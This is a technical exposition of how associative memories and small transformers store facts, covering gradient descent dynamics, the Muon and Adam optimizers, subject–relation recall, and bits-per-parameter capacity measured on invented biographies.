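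The shape of the frequency distribution affects trained networks as the theory suggests. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that loss fell as a power of model size when the training data followed a power law, and faster when the data were more skewed. When all items were equally frequent, loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. The equal-weight memory similarly fails while d is well below N and succeeds once d is large enough to hold everything.

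Smith and colleagues tested a threshold much like dq(x)² > Q_max on 16 language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They assumed that a concept's signal grows as a power of its frequency and that a larger model has less interference. Model size and the number of scholarly works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in how accurately the models recalled references. They acknowledge that the data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

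What a model stores also depends on factors other than frequency. Every pair takes up the same room in the memory model, but some real tasks need more of a network than others. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a mixture of regression tasks in which the best network of a given width keeps the features with the largest product of frequency and contribution to the task. They then added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

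The memory model also gives every input a single correct answer, unrelated to the answers for other inputs, and keeps the embeddings fixed. Text often allows several continuations, and a model that learns a rule or adjusts its embeddings can exceed the limits that apply to arbitrary pairs. Cabannes and colleagues advise treating a whole transformer as a combination of many associative memories rather than as one large one. In that case, the scaling law for a single matrix need not hold for the model's total parameter count.

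## Training one memory matrix by gradient descent

In a trained model, gradient descent determines how much weight each pair gets. It adds outer products to the matrix in amounts that depend on how often a pair occurs and how well the matrix already recalls it.

### What a single update adds

Suppose the matrix W should return output y for cue x, and let P(z|x) be the probability that softmax gives to output z. The cross-entropy loss for this pair is

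ℓ = −ln P(y|x) = −u_yᵀWe_x + ln Σ_z exp(u_zᵀWe_x)

Each score u_zᵀWe_x is linear in W, and its gradient is the outer product u_z e_xᵀ. The gradient of the loss is therefore

∇ℓ = −u_y e_xᵀ + Σ_z P(z|x) u_z e_xᵀ = −(1 − P(y|x)) (u_y − ū) e_xᵀ

Here ū is the average unembedding vector of the wrong outputs, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η:

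W_new = W + η (1 − P(y|x)) (u_y − ū) e_xᵀ

The update adds the pair's outer product, scaled by the remaining error 1 − P(y|x), and subtracts a mixture of the wrong answers' outer products. With many random output vectors, this mixture starts close to zero because unrelated vectors average out. A matrix that starts at zero therefore remains a weighted sum of outer products throughout training. If each update uses the whole dataset, each pair's term is also multiplied by its frequency p(x).

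### A frequent pair and a rare pair

Take a matrix that stores two pairs, one with 90% of the occurrences and one with 10%. There are only two outputs, so each pair's answer is the other's wrong answer. All vectors have length one, the output vectors are orthogonal and the cues overlap by a. A pair's margin m is its correct score minus its wrong score, so the matrix recalls the pair if m is positive. The remaining error is 1/(1 + exp(m)), and an update on the whole dataset changes the margins by

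Δm₁ = 2η [p₁/(1 + exp(m₁)) − a p₂/(1 + exp(m₂))]

Δm₂ = 2η [p₂/(1 + exp(m₂)) − a p₁/(1 + exp(m₁))]

The table follows both margins from W = 0 with η = 5.

| Updates | Frequent pair, a = 0 | Rare pair, a = 0 | Frequent pair, a = 0.5 | Rare pair, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 4.60 | 0.88 | 3.95 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 1.17 | 3.76 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 4.77 | 1.41 | 3.67 | 0.15 |

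With orthogonal cues (a = 0), one update is enough to recall both pairs, although the frequent pair's margin is nine times the rare pair's. The frequent pair then has little error left, so its margin almost stops growing and the rare pair's margin starts to catch up.

*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) proves that in this case each margin grows only logarithmically with the number of updates t, roughly as ln(2ηp(x)t). The margins are about 9.1 and 6.9 after 1,000 updates, and 16.0 and 13.8 after a million. The gap between them stays near ln 9, or 2.2, so it becomes a shrinking share of the margins. With more than two orthogonal outputs, the matrix likewise approaches a sum that gives every pair equal weight, whatever its frequency. Apart from a shift that removes the average output, this sum is the Hebbian matrix. The proof for many outputs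 covers gradient flow, the limit of very small steps.

### Overlapping cues and loss spikes

With an overlap of 0.5, the first update worsens recall of the rare pair. The frequent pair adds a large multiple of (u₁ − u₂)e₁ᵀ to the matrix, and half of its effect carries over to the cue e₂, where it favours the wrong answer. This effect fades once the frequent pair's error has shrunk, and recall of the rare pair recovers by the fourth update.

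Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti describe training as a system of interacting particles. Each particle is one score, w_ij = u_jᵀWe_i, for cue i and output j. If f(x) is the correct output for cue x, an update changes the score by

Δw_ij = η Σ_x p(x) (e_i·e_x) Σ_z P(z|x) u_j·(u_f(x) − u_z)

The embeddings affect the score updates only through their inner products, so frequencies, overlaps and step size determine how the scores develop from a given start. Scores for two cues affect each other only if the cues overlap. This effect can also be helpful, as in the example, where a negative overlap would make each pair's updates raise the other's margin.

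A larger step makes the conflict more visible. With η = 30 and the same overlap of 0.5, the first update takes the rare pair's margin to −10.5, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.05. The loss then drops to 0.45 and 0.02 over the next two updates. With η = 5, the loss never rises, but it is still 0.11 after three updates. Despite the initial rise in loss, the matrix recalls both pairs one update sooner with the larger step.

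If ap₁ exceeds p₂, the loss after the first update is at least η(ap₁ − p₂)p₂, which grows without bound as η increases. The spike is temporary. For two pairs with different answers, Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti proved that any fixed step size eventually gives correct recall, because both margins grow logarithmically while the gap between them stays bounded. In their simulations, larger steps usually reached perfect accuracy sooner, but very large ones could delay it when the two pairs were almost equally frequent.

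They looked for the same behaviour in a simplified two-layer transformer with 64 tokens, trained on 16,384 sequences. The model had to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When they trained only the second layer's output matrix, large steps lowered the loss faster but caused some spikes and made the margins oscillate. Training all three matrices that the task requires caused more frequent spikes, and large steps gave a clearly lower final loss. Wider embeddings, which overlap less, sped up training. The same qualitative pattern therefore appears when several memory matrices train together, although the proofs cover only one.

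### When the matrix is too small

Minimising the loss gives perfect recall if the cues are linearly independent, but when there are more cues than dimensions, it can produce a matrix that makes more errors than necessary.

The three countries from the first example show why. France is at (1, 0), Japan at (0.6, 0.8) and the USA at (0.6, −0.8), and the matrix must now output "yes" or "no" for whether each is in Europe. France's vector is a positive multiple of the sum of the other two, so any matrix that outputs "no" for both Japan and the USA also outputs "no" for France. The matrix can therefore be right about at most two of the countries. If France makes up 40% of the questions and the others 30% each, the lowest possible error rate is 30%.

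The matrix with the lowest cross-entropy loss has an error rate of 60%. Starting from zero, France pulls the matrix towards "yes" with strength 0.40. Japan and the USA pull it towards "no" with a combined strength of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and their sideways pulls cancel. The matrix therefore answers "yes" for all three. If the frequencies are instead 36%, 32% and 32%, the pull towards "no" is stronger, at 0.384 compared with 0.36, and the matrix answers its most frequent question incorrectly.

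Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti found similar cases in two dimensions. At the loss minimum, the error rate was 27 percentage points above the best possible in an example with three cues, and 22 points above in one with 30. Such cases became typical as the number of cues grew well beyond the dimension. The matrix could recall the frequent pairs early in training and forget them later, as the rare pairs pulled it towards the minimum of the loss. These examples have only two outputs. With five outputs, five cues and three dimensions, training favoured the most frequent pairs, as desired.

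### Step size, batch size and Adam

Models usually train on small random samples, or batches, instead of the whole dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes and colleagues approximated the weight q that a pair acquires when each batch contains a single example. If crosstalk and the average wrong answer are negligible, each exposure to the pair changes its weight by

q_new = q + η / (1 + exp(q)/M)

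where M is the number of outputs. With M = 5 and η = 10, a pair seen once has a weight of 8.3 and a pair seen 100 times has 9.1. With η = 0.1, the weights are 0.08 and 3.5. Large steps therefore store a rare pair almost fully the first time it appears, while small steps give much more weight to frequent pairs.

The approximation matched simulations with 100 pairs in 100 dimensions but failed in 10 dimensions, where pairs interfere strongly. Under such interference, a matrix with five dimensions and ten pairs stored each new pair at once with η = 10, but often overwrote others. With η = 0.1, it kept its old pairs but failed to store rare ones. A schedule that starts with large steps and then reduces them can store pairs quickly while there is free space and avoid overwriting them later.

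Large batches have an effect similar to small steps. All examples in a batch share one update, so a pair that appears 50 times in it gets 50 times the weight of a pair that appears once. If the same examples arrive one at a time, each update on a pair reduces its remaining error, so later repeats add less weight. In a simulation with 1,024 examples, 64 updates on batches of 16 led to fewer errors than one update on all of them.

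Small batches use hardware inefficiently and large steps make training unstable, so both are impractical for large transformers. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, is another way to even out the weights of the stored pairs. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's recent size. The simplest version has no running averages and keeps only the sign of each entry. Cabannes and colleagues found that this version reduced errors when batches were large, apparently because it brought the pairs closer to equal weight.

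Layer normalization, which rescales the recalled vector We_x to a fixed length, also helped. It removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen that vector, so training cannot reduce the loss by strengthening a pair whose recalled vector already points in the right direction. Cabannes and colleagues conjecture that this limits the weight of well-learned pairs.

### Muon

Adam treats the entries of a matrix separately, although a stored pair is spread over all of them. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the gradient as a whole. Any matrix equals a sum

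G = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

in which the a vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, as are the b vectors. The numbers s are the singular values. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to one and uses a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … as its update. In practice, it approximates this sum with a few rounds of matrix multiplication and works on a running total of past gradients.

If the embeddings are orthonormal and there are many outputs, the first gradient step is close to Σ p(x) u_f(x) e_xᵀ. When every cue has its own answer, this sum is already a singular value decomposition, with the pairs' frequencies as singular values. Muon replaces these frequencies with ones, so it stores rare and frequent pairs equally strongly. This benefit depends on having many different answers. In the earlier example with two outputs, both pairs change the matrix along the same direction, u₁ − u₂, so the gradient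 has only one nonzero singular value and Muon preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the pairs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved that Muon keeps recall balanced when the embeddings are orthonormal and there are two frequency classes. Suppose a fifth of 999 facts account for 80% of occurrences. One gradient descent step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 0.9 gives the rare ones only about 0.002. With Muon, the two probabilities are almost equal. The sign-only version of Adam can match Muon for some orthonormal embeddings but do much worse for others.

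Wang and colleagues tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon by training language models with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps. They used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The table gives the validation loss for a standard MLP and for a gated one, which has a third weight matrix.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Standard MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.88 |
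| Query and key | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| Value and output | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.57 | 3.51 |

Using Muon for the value, output and MLP matrices gave about 95% of the full improvement. Using it for only the query and key matrices gave 9%, although they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. Models with 700 million parameters showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that Muon helps most where a transformer stores associations. This conclusion depends partly on how they classify the matrices, because key matrices also act as associative memories in the copying task above.

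In a second experiment, the researchers tested rare facts directly by training a model of the same size on questions about 32,768 invented people. The most common person had 196,608 training examples and half of the people had six each, a distribution with a Zipf exponent of about 1. Models trained with Muon, Adam or gradient descent with momentum all learned the facts about people with many examples almost perfectly. For people with few examples, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did better still. Muon kept most of its advantage when the query and key matrices were trained with Adam, but lost most of it when it was used only for those matrices.

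These results extend beyond the proof, which assumes orthonormal embeddings and therefore no more facts than dimensions. To support this assumption, Wang and colleagues measured the angles between the vectors for 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and found averages of nearly 90 degrees. But random vectors have similar angles, so this measurement does not rule out crosstalk.

### How quickly the loss falls

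Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, tracked the loss during training, again with orthonormal embeddings and a matrix that starts at zero. They omitted momentum and divided the facts into large groups, with all facts in a group equally frequent. With gradient descent, a fact's loss falls as 1/(p(x)t), so a fact 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many updates to reach the same loss. With Muon and a step size of one, every fact's loss falls roughly as exp(−t), whatever its frequency.

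This exponential advantage depends on noiseless data. If some training answers are wrong at random, the best margins are finite, and Muon eventually oscillates around them because its updates don't shrink with the error. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but slow down learning. Li and colleagues balanced the two by choosing the step size according to the number of updates T. For group frequencies that follow a power law with exponent α > 1, the loss above its minimum then satisfies, apart from logarithmic factors,

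gradient descent: at least T^(−(1 − 1/α))

Muon: at most T^(−2)

If α = 2, gradient descent needs at least 100 times as many updates to cut this excess loss to a tenth, while Muon needs about three times as many. The exponent for gradient descent is the same as in the law for pairs missing from the training data, for a similar reason. The most frequent group limits the step size, so after T updates gradient descent has learned only facts with a frequency of at least about 1/T.

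Larger effective steps explain only part of the difference. Rescaling every gradient descent update to the same length made training faster, but it was still slower and less balanced than with Muon. Li and colleagues also trained language models with about 100 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens, trying seven learning rates for each amount of data. The excess loss followed a power law for both methods and fell faster with Muon. These results support Muon's advantage over gradient descent outside the idealised model, but the experiment did not include Adam, which is the more relevant comparison for language models.

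### More pairs than dimensions

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* uses random Gaussian embeddings instead of assuming orthogonal ones, and the number of pairs can far exceed d. After one Muon update from zero on the full distribution, the matrix recalls about the d^(1 + 1/(2α)) most frequent pairs, d times as many as after one step of gradient descent. For d = 1,000 and α = 2, that is roughly 5,600 pairs compared with six, ignoring logarithmic factors.

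A few very common pairs produce the largest singular values of the first gradient, while most singular values are about d^(−α). Raising these small values to one multiplies the signal of a rare pair by about d^α. The pair at rank i, whose frequency is about i^(−α), then has a signal of about (d/i)^α. Crosstalk is about 1/√d, so the signal exceeds it for pairs up to rank d^(1 + 1/(2α)). Newton's method, which also uses the second derivatives of the loss, recalls no more pairs than this after its first step, again up to logarithmic factors.

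Muon needs large batches to reach this number, because a batch of B examples contains only about the B^(1/α) most frequent pairs. With d = 1,000 and α = 2, gradient descent stops improving once the batch exceeds about 32 examples, while Muon keeps improving up to about 32 million. At a batch size of 1,024, the limits are about six pairs for gradient descent and 32 for Muon.

The advantage shrinks over several updates. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* derives the number of recalled pairs with a simplified gradient, which treats each pair as either perfectly learned or not learned at all. For α = 2, this number grows as d raised to the following powers.

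| Updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Muon | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 1.82 |

Gradient descent is four updates behind Muon, and both exponents approach 2, the maximum for any d-by-d matrix. Once the most common pairs stop contributing much to the gradient, its singular values are closer to equal, so Muon has less to correct. But to keep up, gradient descent must use steps that grow rapidly during training, which is numerically unstable when α is large.

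Simulations with exact gradients largely agree with these predictions. One Muon update on 100,000 pairs gave the predicted exponents. The exponents also matched over several updates with 250,000 pairs, except when α was small and there were many updates. After up to 500 updates, capacity was close to proportional to d². Muon lost part of its advantage when the input embeddings varied much more in some directions than in others, but Newton's method did not. This matters for real models because their embeddings are far from evenly spread.

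The same researchers also trained two-layer transformers on a copying task. Muon and Adam performed similarly when all tokens were equally common, but Adam's accuracy fell much more than Muon's as token frequencies became more unequal. The prediction about batch size failed here, since Muon reached nearly perfect accuracy with smaller batches than Adam or gradient descent needed.

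## A one-layer transformer that stores subject–relation facts

The cue for a fact has two parts, a subject and a relation. To recall the capital of France, a model has to combine the tokens "France" and "capital", which can appear anywhere in the text, so applying one matrix to a single token's embedding is not enough. Nichani and colleagues studied how a single transformer layer can recall such facts using several memory matrices.

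### The task

There are S subjects and R relations, and every subject–relation pair has one answer, which makes N = SR facts. Each relation has its own list of at most D answers, and no answer is on two lists, so a capital, for example, is never also a currency. Several subjects can share an answer, as France and Germany share the euro.

A prompt has L tokens. The subject and the relation occupy two random positions, the last position holds the same end token in every prompt, and random noise tokens fill the rest. With L = 8, a prompt might be "noise, noise, capital, noise, France, noise, noise, end". The model has to find "capital" and "France" among the noise and then recall "Paris".

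The network has H attention heads followed by an MLP with m hidden units. Each head has inner dimension d_h, which limits the rank of its output-value matrix. The attention layer has 4Hdd_h weights and the MLP has 2md. Every token has a fixed random unit vector that serves as both its embedding and its unembedding. The model returns the token with the highest score.

### Finding the two tokens

Nichani and colleagues built two networks by hand that solve the task, one with attention only and one with an MLP. Both start by dividing the subjects and relations into groups and assigning heads to each group. A group contains only subjects or only relations, so a prompt includes at most one of its members. The key-query matrix of a head is

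W_KᵀW_Q = β (Σ_z e_z + ½ e_end) e_endᵀ, where the sum runs over the tokens z in the head's group.

This is an outer-product memory whose cue is the end token. Apart from crosstalk, it gives a score of β to members of the group, β/2 to the end token and zero to everything else. If β = 20 and an eight-token prompt contains France, a member of the group, softmax gives France more than 99.99% of the weight. If the prompt instead contains no member of the group, the end token gets 99.97%, and the head adds almost nothing because the output-value matrix maps the end token to zero.

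Crosstalk limits the size of a group. For d = 768, the overlap between an outside token and the sum of ten group vectors is typically √(10/768), or 0.11, well below the end token's ½. With 200 vectors it is typically 0.51, and the head can no longer separate members from outside tokens. The maximum group size is therefore about d divided by a logarithmic factor.

### Adding up candidate answers

In the attention-only network, the output-value matrix maps each token to the sum of the answers that go with it. It maps "France" to Paris plus the euro, and "capital" to Paris plus every other capital. The layer then adds the outputs of the two heads.

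| Answer | Score from France | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Paris goes with both tokens. The construction keeps the crosstalk in each head's scores below 0.2, so Paris scores at least 1.6 and every other answer at most 1.4.

This method works only because the relations have separate lists of answers. Suppose instead that Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, and someone else was born in New York. If the prompt is about where Jack was born, the head for Jack and the head for "born in" each add 1 to both cities, so Boston and New York tie at 2.

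### Looking up the pair in the MLP

In the other network, attention only passes the two tokens on. Several heads share each group, which gives their combined output-value matrix a high enough rank to copy a token's vector. The heads project subjects onto one half of the space and relations onto the other half, and the MLP receives the sum s + r of the two projected vectors. It stores all the facts with the same Hermite polynomial method as the MLP memory for single cues. Apart from a constant factor, its output is approximately

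F(s + r) ≈ Σ (s′·s)^p (r′·r)^k u′

The sum runs over all stored facts, each with subject s′, relation r′ and answer u′, and the powers p and k are odd numbers of at least 3. Because the formula multiplies the two overlaps, a fact contributes much only if both its subject and its relation match. When the cue is France and "capital," the fact about the euro matches on the subject, but for d = 768 the overlap between two unrelated relations is typically 5% of a full match, which becomes about 0.01% when cubed. In the attention-only network, the euro scored half as much as Paris. The lookup also separates Jack's two cities, because "Jack, born in" and "Jack, works in" are different cues.

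The attention layer's output also feeds directly into the final scores and raises those of the tokens "France" and "capital". Nichani and colleagues therefore scale up the MLP's second matrix until the answer scores higher than both.

### How large the network must be

The two networks have the following minimum sizes, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Attention only | Attention and MLP |
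|---|---|---|
| d | The larger of R and D | A small power of S and R |
| Hd_h | S + R | S + R |
| m | No MLP | Largest number of facts with the same answer |
| md | No MLP | SR |

Nichani and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the random embeddings, a network of this size can answer every prompt correctly. The result for the MLP again assumes that its nonlinear function is a polynomial of high enough degree.

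The attention-only network needs on the order of SR weights if D ≤ R ≤ S. It needs more if relations have many possible answers, because the head for a relation must add up all D of them in d dimensions. For example, with 200 countries and 10 relations in which every country has a different answer, D is 200. To store these 2,000 facts, the attention-only network needs d × Hd_h to be about 42,000, whereas the MLP network only needs md to be about 2,000.

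By the usual counting argument, no network with weights of limited precision can do much better than SR weights. A model that has learned random facts perfectly must contain at least

SR log₂ D + (1 − c) RD log₂(V/D) bits

Here V is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between zero and one. The first term is the number of bits needed to choose each fact's answer from its relation's list, and the second is the number needed to record which tokens are on each list. For 10,000 subjects, 10 relations, 100 answers per relation and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is about 664,000 bits and the second at most 9,000. The bound leaves out the embeddings and assumes that the model receives the subject and relation directly. Having to find them among noise could only increase the number of bits needed.

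To test these predictions, Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many shapes on 32-token prompts and searched for the largest set of facts each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of weights. This held with different numbers of heads, when every subject had its own answer, and when subjects far outnumbered relations. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, the networks could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights, and vice versa, as long as the attention layer was large enough to filter out the noise. Since capacity depended on the total number of weights, the trained networks probably stored facts in both the MLP and the attention layer. But we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they used either of the two constructions.

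### How much attention can store without an MLP

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, asked how much an attention layer can store when the prompts have no subject–relation structure. They proved that one layer can learn the next token for at least Hd_h + d arbitrary sequences of any length. With H = 12 heads of dimension d_h = 64 and d = 768, that is 1,536 sequences. The best previous bound, H(d_h − 1) + 1, gives 757 and applies only to limited context lengths.

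Both numbers are far smaller than the layer's 2.4 million attention weights. One reason is that the proof requires the layer to reproduce a target vector for every sequence, which is harder than top-1 retrieval. When Dana and colleagues trained attention layers on all 2,500 two-token sequences from a 50-token vocabulary, capacity grew in proportion to Hd_h², much faster than the bound. When d_h = d, capacity is therefore proportional to the number of attention weights, as in the task with subjects and relations.

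The limits change if a prompt has several correct continuations and the model has to learn the probability of each. If d is less than V − 1, there are sets of next-token distributions that no transformer can reproduce exactly, however many layers it has.

### Training learns relations before subjects

Nichani and colleagues also analysed how training stores the facts, using a simplified model. It has no MLP, it leaves out the softmax in the attention layer, and its embeddings are orthogonal, so there is no crosstalk. The score of answer a is then

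Σ_t g(z_t) v(a, z_t), where the sum runs over the tokens z_t of the prompt.

Here g(z) is the attention that token z receives, and v(a, z) is how strongly z supports answer a. Both start near zero. The gradient of each is proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially at first, at a rate of

p(z) × ‖p*(·|z) − p₀‖

where p(z) is the share of prompts that contain z, p*(·|z) is the distribution of answers in those prompts, and p₀ gives every answer the same probability. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two distributions, treated as vectors.

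In an example with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, two subjects share each answer. A relation appears in a quarter of the prompts, and its rate is 0.25 × 0.31, or 0.077. A subject appears in a sixteenth, and its rate is 0.0625 × 0.47, or 0.029. When the relation weights have grown 10,000-fold, the subject weights have grown only about 20-fold.

When Nichani and colleagues trained the model with these numbers of subjects, relations and answers, the loss fell in two steps. It began at ln 32, or 3.47, because the model gave all 32 answers the same probability. It then stayed for a while at ln 8, or 2.08, before falling to zero. On this plateau, the model has learned which answers go with each relation but ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues call this hallucination, since the answer is plausible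 but usually wrong. However, the model gives each of the eight answers a probability of about one-eighth, so the plateau does not explain false answers given with high confidence.

They proved that the plateau occurs if the initial weights are small enough, all facts are equally frequent, there are enough different noise tokens, and the number of subjects S is at least 8R√(2D). With 4 relations and 8 answers each, this last condition requires at least 128 subjects. The experiment had only 16, so the plateau can also occur when the condition isn't met. It also appeared in a model with softmax attention and random embeddings.

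Training always drives the loss to zero in the simplified model. The difference between g(z)² and the sum of v(a, z)² over all answers stays constant during training. This difference starts out positive, so g(z) can never reach zero, where learning could get stuck. Training can then stop only when the gradient for each subject and each relation vanishes. At that point, answers that belong to other subjects or other relations have zero probability, which leaves only the correct answer.

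### How the optimizer changes the order

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, measured the delay between learning relations and learning subjects in a version of the task where every fact has its own answer. In this version, the probability of the correct answer is the product of a subject factor and a relation factor. Under gradient flow with S subjects and R relations, the subject factor takes about √(S/R) times as long as the relation factor to reach a given accuracy, up to logarithmic factors. The initial growth rates of the two factors differ by the same ratio, which is 2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations and about 37 for 8,192 subjects and 6 relations.

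With Muon, the ratio is close to 1. Muon equalizes the singular values of the subject and relation parts of the output-value matrix's gradient, so both parts of the matrix grow at the same speed. As with a single memory matrix, Muon avoids most of the slowdown near the end of training.

For the sign-only version of Adam, whether the model learns relations or subjects first depends on the embeddings as well as the task. Li and colleagues compared eight sets of orthonormal embeddings. With one set, subjects took about √R times as long to learn as relations, and with some others the model learned subjects first.

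The proofs assume linear attention, orthonormal embeddings and equal starting values for subjects and relations. The predicted ratios also held when Li and colleagues trained the attention layer with random batches and momentum. They then trained a language model with 35 million parameters on questions about 8,192 invented people with six attributes each. With every optimizer, the model confused people far more often than attributes. Errors about people fell earliest with Muon, later with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and last with stochastic gradient descent, which made little progress on them before step 10,000. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy. In this model, Muon shortened the stage in which relations were learned better than subjects but did not remove it.

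### Limited data and long prompts

These analyses of training on subject–relation facts assume orthogonal embeddings, and the proofs also assume unlimited data. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) removed both assumptions but simplified the task. Each prompt contains one informative token, marked by a special vector, and each of the N possible tokens has its own answer. They studied three gradient steps, which update the value matrix, then the key-query matrix, then the value matrix again.

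Before training, attention gives all L tokens equal weight, so the informative token makes up only 1/L of what the value matrix receives. In a limited sample, noise tokens also correlate with answers by chance, and overlapping embeddings spread these errors to other tokens. Without an MLP, the three steps succeed if, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

d² ≥ max(N, N^(2/3) L^(8/3) / T^(4/3))

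where T is the number of training prompts. For N = 10,000, about 92,000 prompts are needed for every token to appear as the informative one. With this much data, 100 dimensions are enough if prompts have 100 tokens, but prompts of 5,000 tokens require about 900 dimensions. A million training prompts would reduce this to about 180. More data can therefore make up for a smaller network, and long prompts increase the need for both.

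Simulations supported the formula. When L grew in proportion to N and T was N ln N, the number of weights required grew as N^2.02, close to the predicted N². With N^1.5 training prompts, the exponent fell to 1.42; the predicted value was 1.33.

Part of this overhead comes from stopping after three steps. When Vural and colleagues trained the model with Adam for 16 passes through the data, the number of weights required came close to the minimum even for long prompts, although more data and shorter prompts still helped. They also proved that some of the trade-off is unavoidable for any method that relies on noisy measurements of the attention layer's initial outputs. Such a method needs T to be at least about N × min(1, L/d²), which is a weaker requirement than the three-step method's.

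### Recalling facts from examples

A prompt can also indicate a relation through examples instead of naming it. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives two subjects with their answers and then a third subject, as in "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York, Bob." The model must output the relation, here "born in," and then Bob's birthplace. The facts are already stored in a fixed MLP, which returns the third part of a fact when given the other two. Fine-tuning changes only the attention weights.

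Equal attention to the four example tokens cannot distinguish "born in" from "works in" if Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, while Alice was born in New York and works in Boston. The MLP squares its inputs, so a relation's score depends on the products of the attention weights of the tokens it links. If all four weights are 0.25, both relations score 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. If Jack and Boston each have a weight of 0.3 and Alice and New York each have a weight of 0.2, "born in" scores 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, while "works in" scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. The model can therefore identify the relation by paying more attention to one example than to the other.

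In the simplest case, with three subjects, gradient descent first reaches equal weights, where the two relations tie. A small random change to the weights breaks the tie, and further training increases the difference between the examples. For larger sets of facts, Huang and colleagues proved that the number of fine-tuning prompts needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight prompts were often enough. The same uneven attention appeared when they trained the MLP on the facts instead of constructing it by hand.

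The proof is for a model with orthogonal embeddings in which only the part of attention that depends on token positions is trained. It also relies on training data that name the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the model's accuracy cannot exceed one-third.

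## Small language models trained on invented biographies

To measure how much a language model can store, researchers invent people and draw their attributes at random. The text then contains a known number of bits, and a model that beats chance on a person's attributes must have stored something about that person. Real facts are a poor test because nobody knows how often each one appears in the training text, and a model can often guess the answer, for example by inferring a birthplace from a surname.

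### The bits in one biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. She grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The information in each attribute is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can take.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
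|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model must also store which of 160 million possible names occur. For a million people, this adds about log₂ 160, or 7.3, bits per person, which brings the total for the million biographies to roughly 55 million bits.

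Most models learn only part of this, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the stored information from the loss:

stored bits = N (log₂ 160,000,000 − L_name) + N (47.6 − L_attributes)

N is the number of people, and the two losses are averages per person, in bits. A model that has narrowed Anya's major down to ten equally likely subjects gets credit for 3.3 of the 6.64 bits. The loss on the other words in the sentences does not count.

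### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each biography used a random choice from 50 sentence templates for each attribute and put the sentences in random order, so even 1,000 exposures to a person rarely repeated the same text. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The parameter counts include embeddings, but only for the 3,275 tokens that occur in the biographies.

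The models could also answer questions about what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. Accuracy stayed close to that on the original biographies, except in models at the limit of their capacity, where it was about 1.2 times lower. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored nearly as many bits, but the same researchers had earlier found that fine-tuning could extract almost none of the knowledge stored this way.

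Storage grows in proportion to parameters, as the theory of Nichani and colleagues predicts, but it would do so under any other efficient storage scheme too. The number of bits stored per parameter is more informative. The best 768-by-768 matrix for random embeddings should store about 1.1 bits per weight, not counting embeddings. A trained transformer stores about twice as much per parameter, so its nonlinear functions, its trained embeddings or both must add capacity.

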